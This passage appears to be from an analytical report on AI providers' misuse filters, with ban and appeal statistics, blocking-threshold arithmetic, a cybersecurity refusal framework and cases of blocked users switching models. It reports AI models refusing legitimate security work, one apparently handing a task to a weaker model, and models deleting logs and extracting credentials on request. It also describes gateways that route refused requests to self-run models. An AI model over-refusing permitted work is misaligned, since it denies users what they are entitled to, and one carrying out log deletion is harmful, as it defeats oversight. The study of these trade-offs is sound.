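| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither of the last two columns gives the false discovery rate, the share of all bans that fell on legitimate users, though both are easy to mistake for error rates. Anthropic overturned fewer than four in every thousand bans in 2026, which a supporter could cite in its defense, and more than one appeal in ten succeeded, which a critic could cite against it.

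### From appeals to an error rate

The holders of about 11 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 never appealed, so any estimate of wrongful bans depends on an assumption about those accounts. If only the overturned bans were wrong, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million, nearly 29 times as many.

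People who appeal are not typical of everyone who is banned. Someone banned by mistake has a better case, and so more reason to appeal, which suggests that 1.2 million is too high. But many people banned by mistake probably won't bother, as with complaints about filters, and Anthropic warns on its appeals page that replies are slower than usual. Rule-breakers also lose almost nothing by appealing. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions, requires large platforms to publish data on complaints. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tallies these data for the second half of 2025 and finds that YouTube alone imposed 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded.

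Reviewers also make mistakes. They are no more able than a classifier to see a penetration tester's contract, and they may believe an intruder's story. If Anthropic also had a backlog in June, some of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided, and the success rate among decided appeals was higher than 10.6 percent.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that reviewers never restore a rule-breaker's account. If *w* is the share of bans that were wrong, *a* the chance that a wrongly banned user appeals, and *r* the chance that a reviewer then restores the account, then

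overturned bans / all bans = *w* × *a* × *r*.

Anthropic publishes enough to calculate the left side, 0.37 percent, but not *a* or *r*. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers recognised all of those errors, there were 84,000 wrongful bans, or 0.7 percent of all bans. If one in twenty appealed and reviewers recognised half of those errors, there were about 1.7 million, or 15 percent. The number of wrongful bans could therefore be above 1.2 million. It could also be below 42,000, because reviewers may have restored some accounts that deserved the ban.

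### Different kinds of ban in one total

Anthropic bans accounts for repeated breaches of its usage policy, other breaches of its terms, and sign-ups from countries it doesn't serve. Its ban total therefore counts people who asked for ransomware together with ordinary users in unsupported countries, and presumably with payment fraudsters and people running duplicate accounts.

A ban based on location can be correct by Anthropic's standard even if the user did nothing harmful. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification showed a Russian passport* (2026) describes complaints about such bans from October. A reviewer who applied the company's regional rules might uphold all of those bans.

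Facebook's figures show how much information can be lost when different kinds of account closures are combined into one total. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the company's reasons for closing accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025.

| Reason for closure | Accounts closed | Appeals as share of closures | Restored as share of appeals | Restored as share of closures |
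|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account integrity | 106.3 million | 2.7% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Fraud and deception | 320,000 | 37% | 36% | 13% |
| All other reasons | 2.1 million | 40% | 31% | 12% |
| Total | 108.7 million | 3.5% | 23% | 0.8% |

Account integrity, a category that includes fake accounts, made up 98 percent of the closures, and the holders of these accounts rarely appealed. Outside that category, about 40 percent of users appealed, and Meta restored roughly one in eight of the closed accounts. The overall figure of 0.8 percent does not show these higher rates. The percentages are approximate because some appeals concern accounts that Meta closed in an earlier period.

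Anthropic's users appealed at the same overall rate as Facebook's, 3.5 percent, and the rate may vary just as much within Anthropic's total. If 95 percent of its 11.4 million bans fell on accounts created in bulk, and all 42,000 overturned bans were among the remaining 570,000, then Anthropic overturned 7.4 percent of its bans on ordinary users, about 20 times the published average.

### The jump in 2026

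Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic published these figures without an explanation, and several are possible.

The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026) reports that Claude's paid subscribers more than doubled in 2026, according to an analysis of card payments by about 28 million US consumers. If bans had only doubled too, there would have been about 3 million. Free accounts may have multiplied faster, especially if a few operators were creating them automatically. In that case the share of bans appealed would probably fall, because someone with 10,000 disposable accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. That share hardly changed, but such an operator could also automate the appeals.

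Anthropic may also have enforced its regional rules more strictly. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it complained that companies from places such as China were still reaching its services through subsidiaries elsewhere. At about this time, it also changed how it described its ban count. In August 2025 it mentioned only violations of its usage policy, but in January 2026 it also named its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The broader description already accompanied the figure of 1.45 million, however, so a change in what the company counts cannot by itself explain the later jump.

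New detection systems are another possible cause, since they could have caught more misuse, made more mistakes or both. The strict filters on Fable 5 can't be the main cause, because the public could use that model for only about three days of the period. The classifier released with Opus 4.7 in April fits the timing better, but no published figure links it to bans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) describes a further expansion of detection in August and September, which is too late to have affected these figures but may well raise the next ones. The article is based on Anthropic's filing with US securities regulators, in which the company also estimates that customers who broke the rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the accounts Anthropic has been restricting therefore belong to paying customers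 and are not disposable sign-ups.

The rise in successful appeals is harder to explain by growth alone. At the previous success rate of 3.3 percent, 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 overturned bans, whereas Anthropic overturned about 42,000. Less accurate detection could explain the difference, but so could more lenient reviewers or a single fault that the company later fixed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* describes such a fault, a bug that more than doubled the company's false positives for a very brief part of the fourth quarter of 2025. Monthly figures from Anthropic would help distinguish a one-off failure from a lasting change.

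### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or successful appeals. The company also publishes EU data on complaints, but its definitions make it hard to count lost accounts. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI classes warnings as suspensions and counts two actions over the same piece of content separately. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai.

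Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google may restrict a repeat offender's whole Google account as well as their use of its AI products. The policy describes a way to appeal but gives no totals. Google has disclosed slightly more about advertisers. PPC Land's *Google Ads improves accuracy of account suspensions* notes that the company announced an 80 percent cut in incorrect suspensions but didn't give their number or explain how it identifies them. Anthropic's relative figures for its filters have the same weakness.

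### Appeals on social media

Social media companies publish much more because the DSA requires it. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of 165 million appealed decisions. In Maynard's tally for the second half of 2025, platforms reversed 39.1 percent, but the rate varied widely by company: 46.2 percent at TikTok, 11.8 percent at Snapchat and 9.6 percent at YouTube. Anthropic's 10.6 percent would be near the bottom of that range. But most of these decisions concern posts, so Facebook's 23 percent for closed accounts is a closer comparison.

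A low reversal rate may mean that the original decisions were good, that the reviewers were strict, or that many appeals were baseless. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate, but some figures in the same tally make that hard to accept. The clothing retailer Shein reversed 93.5 percent of the decisions users complained about, and it is unlikely that nearly everything it took down was legitimate.

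Facebook's cybersecurity category shows the same problem. Meta removed 1.58 million items in the EU under these rules in the first half of 2025, received about 41,000 complaints, and restored about 39,000 items. It reversed 94 percent of the removals that users challenged, a far higher share than in any other category it lists, but only 2.5 percent of all removals. The rules deal largely with content such as malicious links, so the figures provide little information about security professionals. But they do show that most of a filter's removals may be correct even when nearly all the challenged ones are reversed.

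Users in the EU can also take disputes to independent bodies, which often side with the user. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes with six social media platforms. Where the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. For account suspensions the figure was 35 percent, but that covers fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases, because the platforms seldom sent the content that had led to the suspension.

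When a platform sends nothing, the centre may rule for the user by default, as it did in over 7,000 of its roughly 10,200 decisions. Default rulings inflate users' success rates at these bodies. Maynard finds that 85.5 percent of decided out-of-court disputes went against the platforms, and asks whether this is because stronger cases reach this stage or because platforms review their own decisions too leniently. Missing evidence is at least as likely a reason. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a dispute body where two of them work, found 84.4 percent of platform decisions unjustified overall, but 72.1 percent in cases with a substantive legal review.

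Even so, these rulings suggest that platforms' own reviewers reject many valid appeals, since a good number of the users had presumably appealed to the platform first. Others may never have had a proper appeal. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* quotes the board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions, on its first case about a disabled account. Many members of the public told the board that they had been unable to appeal, or that a machine seemed to have decided their appeal. The Oversight Board (2026) recommended letting users explain themselves in writing, prioritizing human review in borderline cases, and publishing detailed data on disabled accounts. If AI companies' appeals have similar faults, the companies have wrongly banned more users than the number of overturned bans suggests.

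### Auditing a random sample of bans

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by checking its decisions whether or not anyone appeals. Meta does this for content. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff draw a sample of items the company has acted against and label each one again as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. The share labeled as violating is the precision, and the remainder is the false discovery rate by the company's own standard.

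According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91 percent on Facebook at the end of June 2026, so about 9 percent of enforcement actions were wrong. Appeals would have given a poor estimate of this error rate. In the EU data for early 2025, Meta restored 3 percent of all the posts it had removed from Facebook and 35 percent of those that users challenged. The periods and regions differ, but the audited error rate falls between these two figures and is not close to either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a more flattering figure by measuring wrongful removals as a share of everything people posted. It reports a rate of less than 0.1 percent, which is low mainly because nearly all posts stay up.

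An audit of only 1,000 randomly chosen bans, out of Anthropic's 11.4 million, would provide more information about the overall error rate than the 398,000 appeals do. If careful reviewers found 50 of the 1,000 bans wrong, the best estimate of the error rate would be 5 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. That range corresponds to between roughly 420,000 and 720,000 wrongful bans.

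Reviewing a random sample of bans would still reveal little about security work. No published figure isolates security professionals, and if 1 percent of bans were for suspected hacking, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten such bans. Anthropic would have to sample these bans separately. If it reviewed 400 and found that 80 were wrong, it could estimate the error rate at 20 percent, give or take 4 points.

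Labelling these cases is harder than labelling posts, because proof of permission is rarely in the conversation. Reviewers could ask the banned users for it, but some honest people wouldn't reply, and a client may not want its contract shared. An audit should therefore report unresolved cases separately instead of counting them as correct bans. Providers could also begin with people in their verified access schemes and publish how many they later banned and how many of those they reinstated. Unverified professionals are probably wrongly banned more often, so these figures would underestimate the problem across the field.

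## What a false alarm costs and where to set the threshold

How strict a provider should be depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so even an exact count of wrongful blocks and bans would not be enough to decide it. Banks face the same choice when they screen card payments, and they can roughly estimate the cost of both errors. A missed fraud costs about as much as the thief took, and a wrongly declined payment may lose a sale.

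### The price of a declined payment

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) used about 900 million card transactions from the Spanish bank BBVA. When set to catch about 89 percent of frauds, the bank's existing system raised about 7.6 false alarms for every fraud it caught, meaning that 11.7 percent of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. All the cards in the test had suffered fraud at some point, so about 2.3 percent of their transactions were fraudulent, compared with about 0.014 percent in the full data. At the same setting, ordinary cards would probably produce far more false alarms for every fraud caught.

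The researchers built a new model that also used each card's history, such as its average payment and the number of countries where its owner had used it. They then estimated what each system's errors would cost the bank on 1.85 million test transactions.

| System | False alarms | Cost of false alarms | Missed frauds | Cost of missed frauds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 289,124 | €319,422 | 4,741 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
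| New model, first version | 53,592 | €39,342 | 5,247 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | €183,503 | 4,729 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

The first version cut false alarms by more than 80 percent but would still have cost the bank more than the old system. It missed only about 500 more frauds, but the ones it missed were much larger. When the researchers multiplied each payment's risk score by its amount, false alarms more than doubled and the total cost fell by over 60 percent.

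This ranking depends on the assumption that a false alarm costs the bank very little. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of the wrongly blocked payments would never go through on the same card, and that the bank would lose its 1.75 percent fee on those. For the existing system, that is about €1.10 per false alarm, on an average payment of about €126. This figure leaves out the shop's lost sale and the customer's annoyance. If each false alarm had cost the bank more than about €7, the first version would have been the cheapest of the three. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) used $20 in an example, because refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer. The best filter therefore depends on how many customers the bank loses to false alarms, which Wedge and colleagues left for later work.

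Most of the evidence on lost customers comes from companies with something to sell. American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* reports figures from Fiserv, a payment processor. Among cards with two or more false declines, the number in active use fell by 20 percent. Monthly spending on cards with two or more declines in six months fell by 15 percent compared with cards that had none. But owners of the repeatedly declined cards had been spending about $2,100 a month beforehand, compared with about $850 for the others, and people who spend unusually heavily for a while often cut back anyway.

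Surveys give higher figures. In *Overcoming False Positives* (2015), by the research firm Javelin, 26 percent of declined cardholders had bought less from the shop afterwards and 32 percent had stopped buying there. The fraud-screening company Riskified commissioned that paper, according to PYMNTS's *The Truth About False Positives’ 3X Factor*. Javelin also found that 39 percent of declined cardholders said they had abandoned the card. Fiserv's figures are probably the better guide because they record what people did with their cards, but even they don't show how much of the drop the declines caused. Online shops do treat the problem as real. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for E-Commerce Order Fraud Evaluation* (2022) describes an attempt to build a screening system that accounts for long-term customer satisfaction as well as fraud losses.

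### Alarms that people stop believing

False alarms also use up the attention of whoever has to investigate them. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) examines this problem for software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. The example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log entries a day and one security officer, who also has other duties. Axelsson grouped each day's entries into 100,000 events and assumed that two of them would be attacks.

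Even a detector that catches every attack must keep false alarms to about one per 100,000 events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2 percent of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when one went off. Research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggests that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed raised ten to a thousand times too many false alarms in tests, though a few came close to the target.

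Missing some attacks reduces an alarm's credibility much less. If the detector caught 70 percent of attacks instead of all of them, the share of alarms that were real would fall only from 66 to 58 percent.

A classifier that blocks AI requests automatically works even if nobody trusts its alarms, so a provider can run it at a false discovery rate that would exhaust a human reviewer. Axelsson's limit still applies to controls that depend on staff, such as reviews of suspicious accounts. A provider can therefore justify a lower threshold for switching a request to a weaker model than for sending an account to reviewers.

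*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that involve waiting before responding, as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. An AI provider could similarly wait when misuse takes many requests, because the first few may do little harm and later ones may make the purpose clearer. Waiting would be a bad policy where a single answer could do most of the damage.

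### A rule for when to block

Let *p* be the chance that a request is malicious, *H* the harm if the provider serves a malicious request, and *C* the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Serving the request has an expected cost of *pH*. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

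Elkan gives a general form of this rule that can also include costs for correct decisions. Suppose that *C* is $20, about twelve minutes of work by someone who costs $100 an hour, and that *H* is $100,000. The threshold is then about 0.02 percent. The provider should block a request even if it is 99.9 percent sure that the request is harmless, because the remaining 0.1 percent chance of harm is five times the threshold. At the threshold, stopping one attack is worth about 5,000 needless blocks, which is the reasoning behind the safety margin.

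Banks can apply the rule to each payment separately. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives a threshold equal to the cost of an alert divided by the amount of the payment. If an alert costs €10, the bank should stop a €1,000 payment whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 1 percent. The bank has to contact the cardholder whether or not the alarm is true, so the paper counts the cost of an alert for true alarms too, and its formula therefore has no *C* added to the denominator. When *H* is thousands of times larger than *C*, the two formulas give almost the same answer.

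The rule works only if *p* is a real probability. Höppner and colleagues stress that a score ranking requests only from safest to most suspicious isn't enough. Checking probabilities this small would take a lot of labelling. Among requests with a 0.02 percent chance of being malicious, a provider would have to label about 50,000 to find ten attacks, and it often couldn't tell an attack from an authorised test.

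If the estimate of *H* is high enough, the rule blocks requests by default. Suppose that 100 in a million requests, or 0.01 percent, are malicious. With *H* at $1 million and *C* still at $20, the threshold is about 0.002 percent. The average request's probability of being malicious would be five times that, so the rule would block any request about which the filter had no information. The provider could serve only requests that its filter had identified as safe.

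### When attackers can get the same help elsewhere

Blocking an attacker prevents only the harm they would not go on to do by other means. Elkan warns that people listing the costs of errors can easily measure them from inconsistent baselines. Assuming that a blocked attacker does no harm would be a mistake of this kind if the attacker can switch to another model.

Let *s* be the chance that a blocked attacker gets equally good help elsewhere. The block then prevents an expected harm of *H*(1 − *s*), and the threshold becomes

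*C* / (*C* + *H*(1 − *s*)).

When *s* is 0.9, the threshold in the example rises from 0.02 percent to about 0.2 percent. When *s* is 1, blocking achieves nothing and the provider should serve everyone. The technique that led to the June export controls came close to the second case, since even a small model could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

*C* should include the cost of losing a legitimate user. If a block drives the user away with probability *q*, and losing them costs *L*, then *C* becomes *C* + *qL*. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing a user worth $1,000 adds $10. All the inputs in the following table are invented. The last column shows how many needless blocks would be worth accepting to stop one attack.

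| Illustrative case | *C* | *H* | *s* | Threshold | Needless blocks per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $20 | $100,000 | 0 | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| Most attackers can switch | $20 | $100,000 | 0.9 | 0.2% | 500 |
| Some blocked users also leave | $30 | $100,000 | 0.9 | 0.3% | About 330 |
| Request made during an incident | $2,000 | $100,000 | 0.9 | 17% | 5 |
| Possible catastrophe | $20 | $1 billion | 0.9 | 0.00002% | 5 million |

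The value of *L* depends on whose losses count. When a subscriber leaves, the provider loses the subscription revenue, but society loses little if the subscriber gets the same service from a competitor. Society loses more if the subscriber ends up with worse tools or switches to an unmonitored model, where later misuse is harder to detect.

Legitimate users can switch too, which weakens the argument for looser filters. If they have the same probability *s* as attackers of getting equally good help elsewhere, and switching is no burden to them, then *C* shrinks by the same factor as *H*. The factor (1 − *s*) cancels out, and the threshold goes back to 0.02 percent. Good alternatives therefore justify a looser filter only if attackers switch more easily than legitimate users do, or if switching itself burdens legitimate users. Both are plausible, because an attacker can test several models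 before starting, whereas an employee may need permission to use another one and may have no hardware to run it on. Research on displacement in other fields offers some indirect evidence about *s*, but how easily legitimate users switch matters just as much.

A fallback is a substitute that the provider itself supplies. It lowers *C* because the honest user still gets an answer, but an attacker may get one too, so a block that triggers a fallback can prevent only the extra harm the stronger model would have made possible.

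### What a block costs someone using AI

An estimate of $20 per false alarm may be reasonable for a blocked question that takes a few minutes to rephrase, but it is too low for a job that loses a day of work. Some of the main costs have been measured better than others.

| Cost | Available measurement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker answers after fallback | Anthropic's scores for the same model with strict and loose filters | The value of the lost quality in ordinary security work |
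| Lost sessions | Anthropic's share of sessions with a trigger, and relative cuts in interruptions | Hours lost, and work that users abandoned |
| Delayed incident response | The dates of Hugging Face's response, which put an upper limit on its delay | The actual delay, and any damage it caused |
| Vulnerabilities left unfixed | Refusal rates for code analysis in CyberDualEval | Flaws that stayed open because of a refusal |

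The most direct measurement is of fallback. The gap between the scores of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 measures lost quality but not lost money, and most of the tasks in that test were outside security.

To estimate the cost of refusing to review code for vulnerabilities, we still need to know what developers do after the refusal, since they might find the same flaw with another tool that afternoon. Researchers could take similar software projects, block AI code review in some of them at random, and compare how long flaws stayed open. If one in 100 blocked reviews leaves a flaw open, and one in 100 of those flaws leads to a $100,000 breach, the average blocked review costs $10 in breaches alone.

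The average cost of a false alarm also matters more than the typical cost. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 needless blocks cost $5 each, and the other one delays a response to an attack and costs $50,000. The average is then about $55, but someone who surveyed a few dozen users would probably hear only about $5 losses. A provider that could recognise responders in an emergency, for example through verified access, could set a much higher threshold for blocking them without loosening the filter for everyone else.

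### Where the comparison with fraud fails

Banks can estimate *p* and *H* because fraud is common and each loss is limited. Höppner and colleagues cite a European Central Bank report that put fraud at 0.041 percent of the value of card transactions in the euro payments area in 2016, or €1.8 billion. A bank with that much experience of fraud soon finds out whether its filter is too loose. One bad decision about a €1,000 payment will usually cost it no more than about €1,000.

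Providers have no past cases from which to estimate the worst harms people fear from AI. Suppose a provider expects a dangerous answer to do $100,000 of ordinary harm, but also sees a one-in-10,000 chance that it contributes to a $10 billion disaster. That chance adds $1 million to the expected harm, *H*, ten times as much as the ordinary harm. If the chance is one in a million, it adds only $10,000 and barely affects the threshold. The provider can't tell which chance is right, so the threshold depends mainly on a guess. The problem is worse in biology than in computer security, where attacks are common enough that insurers and victims at least know what many of them cost.

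Banks also learn more from their mistakes than AI providers do. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) lists the usual sources of information about payment screening: manual review, control groups, and chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment. Chargebacks arrive late, but an AI provider gets no comparable report when one of its answers helps an intruder. A bank can also let a random sample of suspicious payments through and accept the losses in exchange for better data. An AI provider could perhaps do this with low-risk code questions, but hardly with requests that might help someone make a weapon.

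A bank can also ask the cardholder about a suspicious payment. If a thief has the card number, the real owner usually knows that the payment is false and has every reason to say so. An AI provider can ask only the person who made the request, who would lie if the request were malicious. Asking the cardholder lets a bank resolve a false alarm easily, but AI providers have no good equivalent. The closest would be asking a penetration tester's client about each job.

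Deciding what counts as one case is also harder. A fraudulent payment is a single event, whereas an intrusion may take thousands of requests. If 1,000 requests contribute equally to an attack that does $100,000 of harm, each accounts for $100, and with *C* at $20 the threshold is about 17 percent. If one request is indispensable and the attacker can't get the answer anywhere else, blocking it prevents $100,000 of harm and the threshold is 0.02 percent. A filter that scores requests one at a time cannot easily distinguish these situations.

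A bank pays for many of its own errors, though the shop and the customer bear some of the cost of a false alarm. An AI provider's errors mostly harm other people, including victims of the attacks it misses and users who are blocked needlessly and may have few alternatives. A provider that considered only its own finances could be too lenient, because it doesn't pay for most attacks, or too strict, because one publicised miss can get its product taken offline.

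The rule can still be useful even though a provider can't calculate the right threshold. The provider could say roughly how many needless blocks it would accept to stop one attack of a given kind. Critics who thought 5,000 too high could then dispute the harm from an attack, the burden of a needless block or the chance of substitution, rather than whether the filter is too strict in general.

### Judging requests by five properties

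A single threshold also doesn't account for how *C* and *H* vary from one request to the next. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* proposes that providers rate each security request on five properties. Researchers at the security company Irregular developed the list with security experts, who wrote example requests and looked for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment. Whenever they found such a pair, they revised the properties.

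| Property | What experts rate | Closest part of the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | *H* |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the resulting harm would be | *H* |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | *s*, since simple help is easier to find elsewhere |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's security | *C* |
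| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such requests | *p* |

The matches in the last column are approximate. For example, technical complexity also affects *C* because an expert answer is worth more to a defender who lacks the expertise. But the framework largely splits the threshold rule into parts that people can judge separately, much as Höppner and colleagues replace a single threshold for all payments with one that varies with the amount.

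Separating the parts can prevent obvious mistakes. One example in the paper is a request to review a configuration file for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and suggest security improvements. Experts rated the request's offensive risk as medium, its defensive benefit as significant and its contribution to an attack as none or almost none. The paper's most restrictive sample policy uses only risk and benefit and refuses the request, while two policies that use all five properties allow it. The second approach is surely right, because a model that contributes nothing to an attack adds little harm, however bad the attack might be.

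The framework can also distinguish requests that standard lists of attack techniques treat as the same. One request is for a way to make software start whenever a Cisco Meraki network device boots, and another is for a way to run a script whenever someone logs into Windows. Attackers use both methods to keep access to a system. The experts rated the Windows request as less risky, simpler and more common among legitimate users, because administrators often need scripts to run at login.

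The ratings exclude users' stated purposes by design. This makes sense for claims of innocence, since anyone can make them, but less sense for admissions of guilt. Three leading models carried out a request to search a company's cloud storage for credentials, download them and delete the logs, but refused the same actions when the user stated a malicious purpose. The paper treats this as an inconsistency. The models should probably have been suspicious of the request to delete the logs in both cases, but a user who announces a crime gives the provider a reason to raise its estimate of *p*. The paper suggests different policies for verified users as a possible extension.

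The framework would need more work before it could be used as a filter. The experts labelled the requests by hand and sometimes disagreed, for instance about how much experience it takes to extract data from the file where Windows servers store password information. The ratings are also categories such as "medium" and "significant", so someone still has to decide how much defensive benefit justifies a medium risk. Because the framework rates one request at a time, an attacker can divide a dangerous job into pieces that all get low ratings. The paper acknowledges this weakness and recommends additional controls that assess multiple requests together.

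The frequency rating covers only legitimate use, but estimating *p* takes the ratio of malicious to legitimate requests. Administrators rarely install a certificate that lets them inspect encrypted traffic, so the paper rates that request as quite uncommon. If attackers ask for it even less often, though, most people who ask are honest and *p* is low. The paper lists the frequency of illegitimate use as a possible addition. Providers could estimate both frequencies from their own logs, but only after deciding which logged requests were malicious.

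## Whether blocked users move to open-weight models

The harm from a false alarm depends partly on how likely it is to drive the user away. The example in the threshold rule assumed a 1 percent chance, but nobody has measured it. In July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed that it had switched to GLM-5.2, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) described growing fears that American guardrails would push customers toward Chinese models.

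People who worry that blocking pushes users to open-weight models usually treat three claims as one: that some blocked users switch, that many do, and that they switch because they were blocked. The first could be true without the second, and the second without the third. For example, use of open-weight models among security staff could double just because the models got cheaper. Named cases prove that some blocked users switch, but the available surveys and usage figures can't show whether many do, because none of them covers refusals.

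### What blocked users have done

Andrew Ng's team is the clearest case after Hugging Face. It was reviewing the security of OpenWorker, an open-source agent that Ng had helped release the week before. According to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, GPT-5.6 Sol mapped possible lines of attack decently but then refused to go further, while Fable 5 apparently tried to hand the task to a weaker model. The team finished the review with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, running inside OpenWorker.

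In this case, the refusals clearly caused the switch, since the team tried the hosted models first and switched only when those models stopped. But Ng doesn't say where the open-weight models ran. If the team used them through a hosting company, that company could have monitored the requests. The team was also unusually well placed to switch, because it had just built a tool that works with any model, and Ng was campaigning for open models at the time. He adds that several security officers had told him they were frustrated with refusals, but he doesn't say that any of them switched.

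Jacob Krell, a senior director at the security company Suzu Labs, instead kept using an older model from the same provider, giving up the newer models' abilities. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Krell describes having "hit the same wall" and still using Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because the guardrails on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploit code. This account fits with Anthropic's introduction of a new classifier with the next version, Opus 4.7. Krell's option will last only as long as Anthropic keeps offering Opus 4.6.

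Hugging Face's move away from hosted models was temporary. On 21 July, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said it had admitted the company to its trusted access programme and was helping its teams use OpenAI's models for defence. Hugging Face's technical timeline lists Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus as the models that had refused, so the company changed provider and also gained verified access.

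| Response to a block | Known example | Who can see the requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request | Mike Loukides, whose news reader had stopped working | The same provider |
| Stay on an older hosted model | Jacob Krell, with Opus 4.6 | The same provider |
| Get verified access | Hugging Face, after the incident | The provider |
| Use an open-weight model | Andrew Ng's team, with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 | Any company that hosts the model |
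| Run an open-weight model on one's own hardware | Hugging Face, during the incident | No provider |
| Do the work by hand or drop it | No named case | No provider |

The lack of a named case in the last row doesn't show that this outcome is rare. A team that drops its AI provider in the middle of an attack is more likely to report it than a programmer who reads the code unaided. Published cases therefore probably overstate how often people switch.

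A user can also switch for only some requests. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* describes the setup mentioned earlier, in which a gateway sends only the refused requests to a model the team controls. If 2 percent of a firm's requests go to that model, the firm counts as having switched in a survey of organisations, but 98 percent of its requests still go to the original provider. Any report of a switching rate should therefore specify whether it is a share of users or of requests.

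### What surveys of security staff cover

In a survey of 536 security and IT professionals worldwide, 53 percent said their organisations used Microsoft Copilot for cybersecurity, 42 percent ChatGPT, 34 percent custom in-house models and 32 percent open-source AI tools (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*).

Neither of the last two figures directly measures how many security teams run open-weight models. An open-source tool can send its requests to a hosted model, as OpenWorker could, and a custom in-house model may be a small detector trained on the company's own logs. Respondents could also choose several answers, so between 34 and 66 percent of organisations used at least one of the two, depending on the overlap. The published results don't show how many had stopped using a hosted model.

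The published survey has no question about refusals. The leading complaints were a lack of transparency in AI decisions, doubts about how well vendors' products work, and invented answers. Respondents may not have had the option of choosing refusals, so their absence from this list doesn't mean they are a minor problem. The SANS Institute (2026) announced the results on 13 July, less than two weeks after Fable 5 had returned with its stricter classifier, so the survey was also too early to capture much reaction to the model.

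A set of interviews gave people more room to bring up refusals themselves. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 people in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The interviews averaged 79 minutes and took place between January 2025 and April 2026. The study reports that 19 participants used public cloud services such as ChatGPT and seven used models on company-owned hardware.

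The study's table of nine technical and operational challenges does not include refusals. Participants complained about unreliable or generic answers, tools that didn't work together, and uncertainty about the law. They could have raised refusals unprompted, as many of them did with attacks on the model itself, a risk that was not on the researchers' list. Refusals were therefore probably not a leading concern for this group.

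That result may not hold for people who do riskier work, or under today's filters. The interviews ended before Fable 5 came out. The participants mostly used models to summarise reports, write search queries and explain unfamiliar logs, which filters seldom block, and only three of the 25 were red teamers. Those who mentioned malware analysis were largely imagining what a model might do. A similar study of malware analysts and penetration testers now could easily find the opposite.

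### What usage figures can reveal

Model routers pass developers' requests to many companies' models, so their records show which models customers choose. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29 percent of the tokens on its router in June 2026, up from 11 percent in April. Tokens are the short pieces of text by which companies measure AI use. GLM-5.2 was among the router's top models within two weeks of its release.

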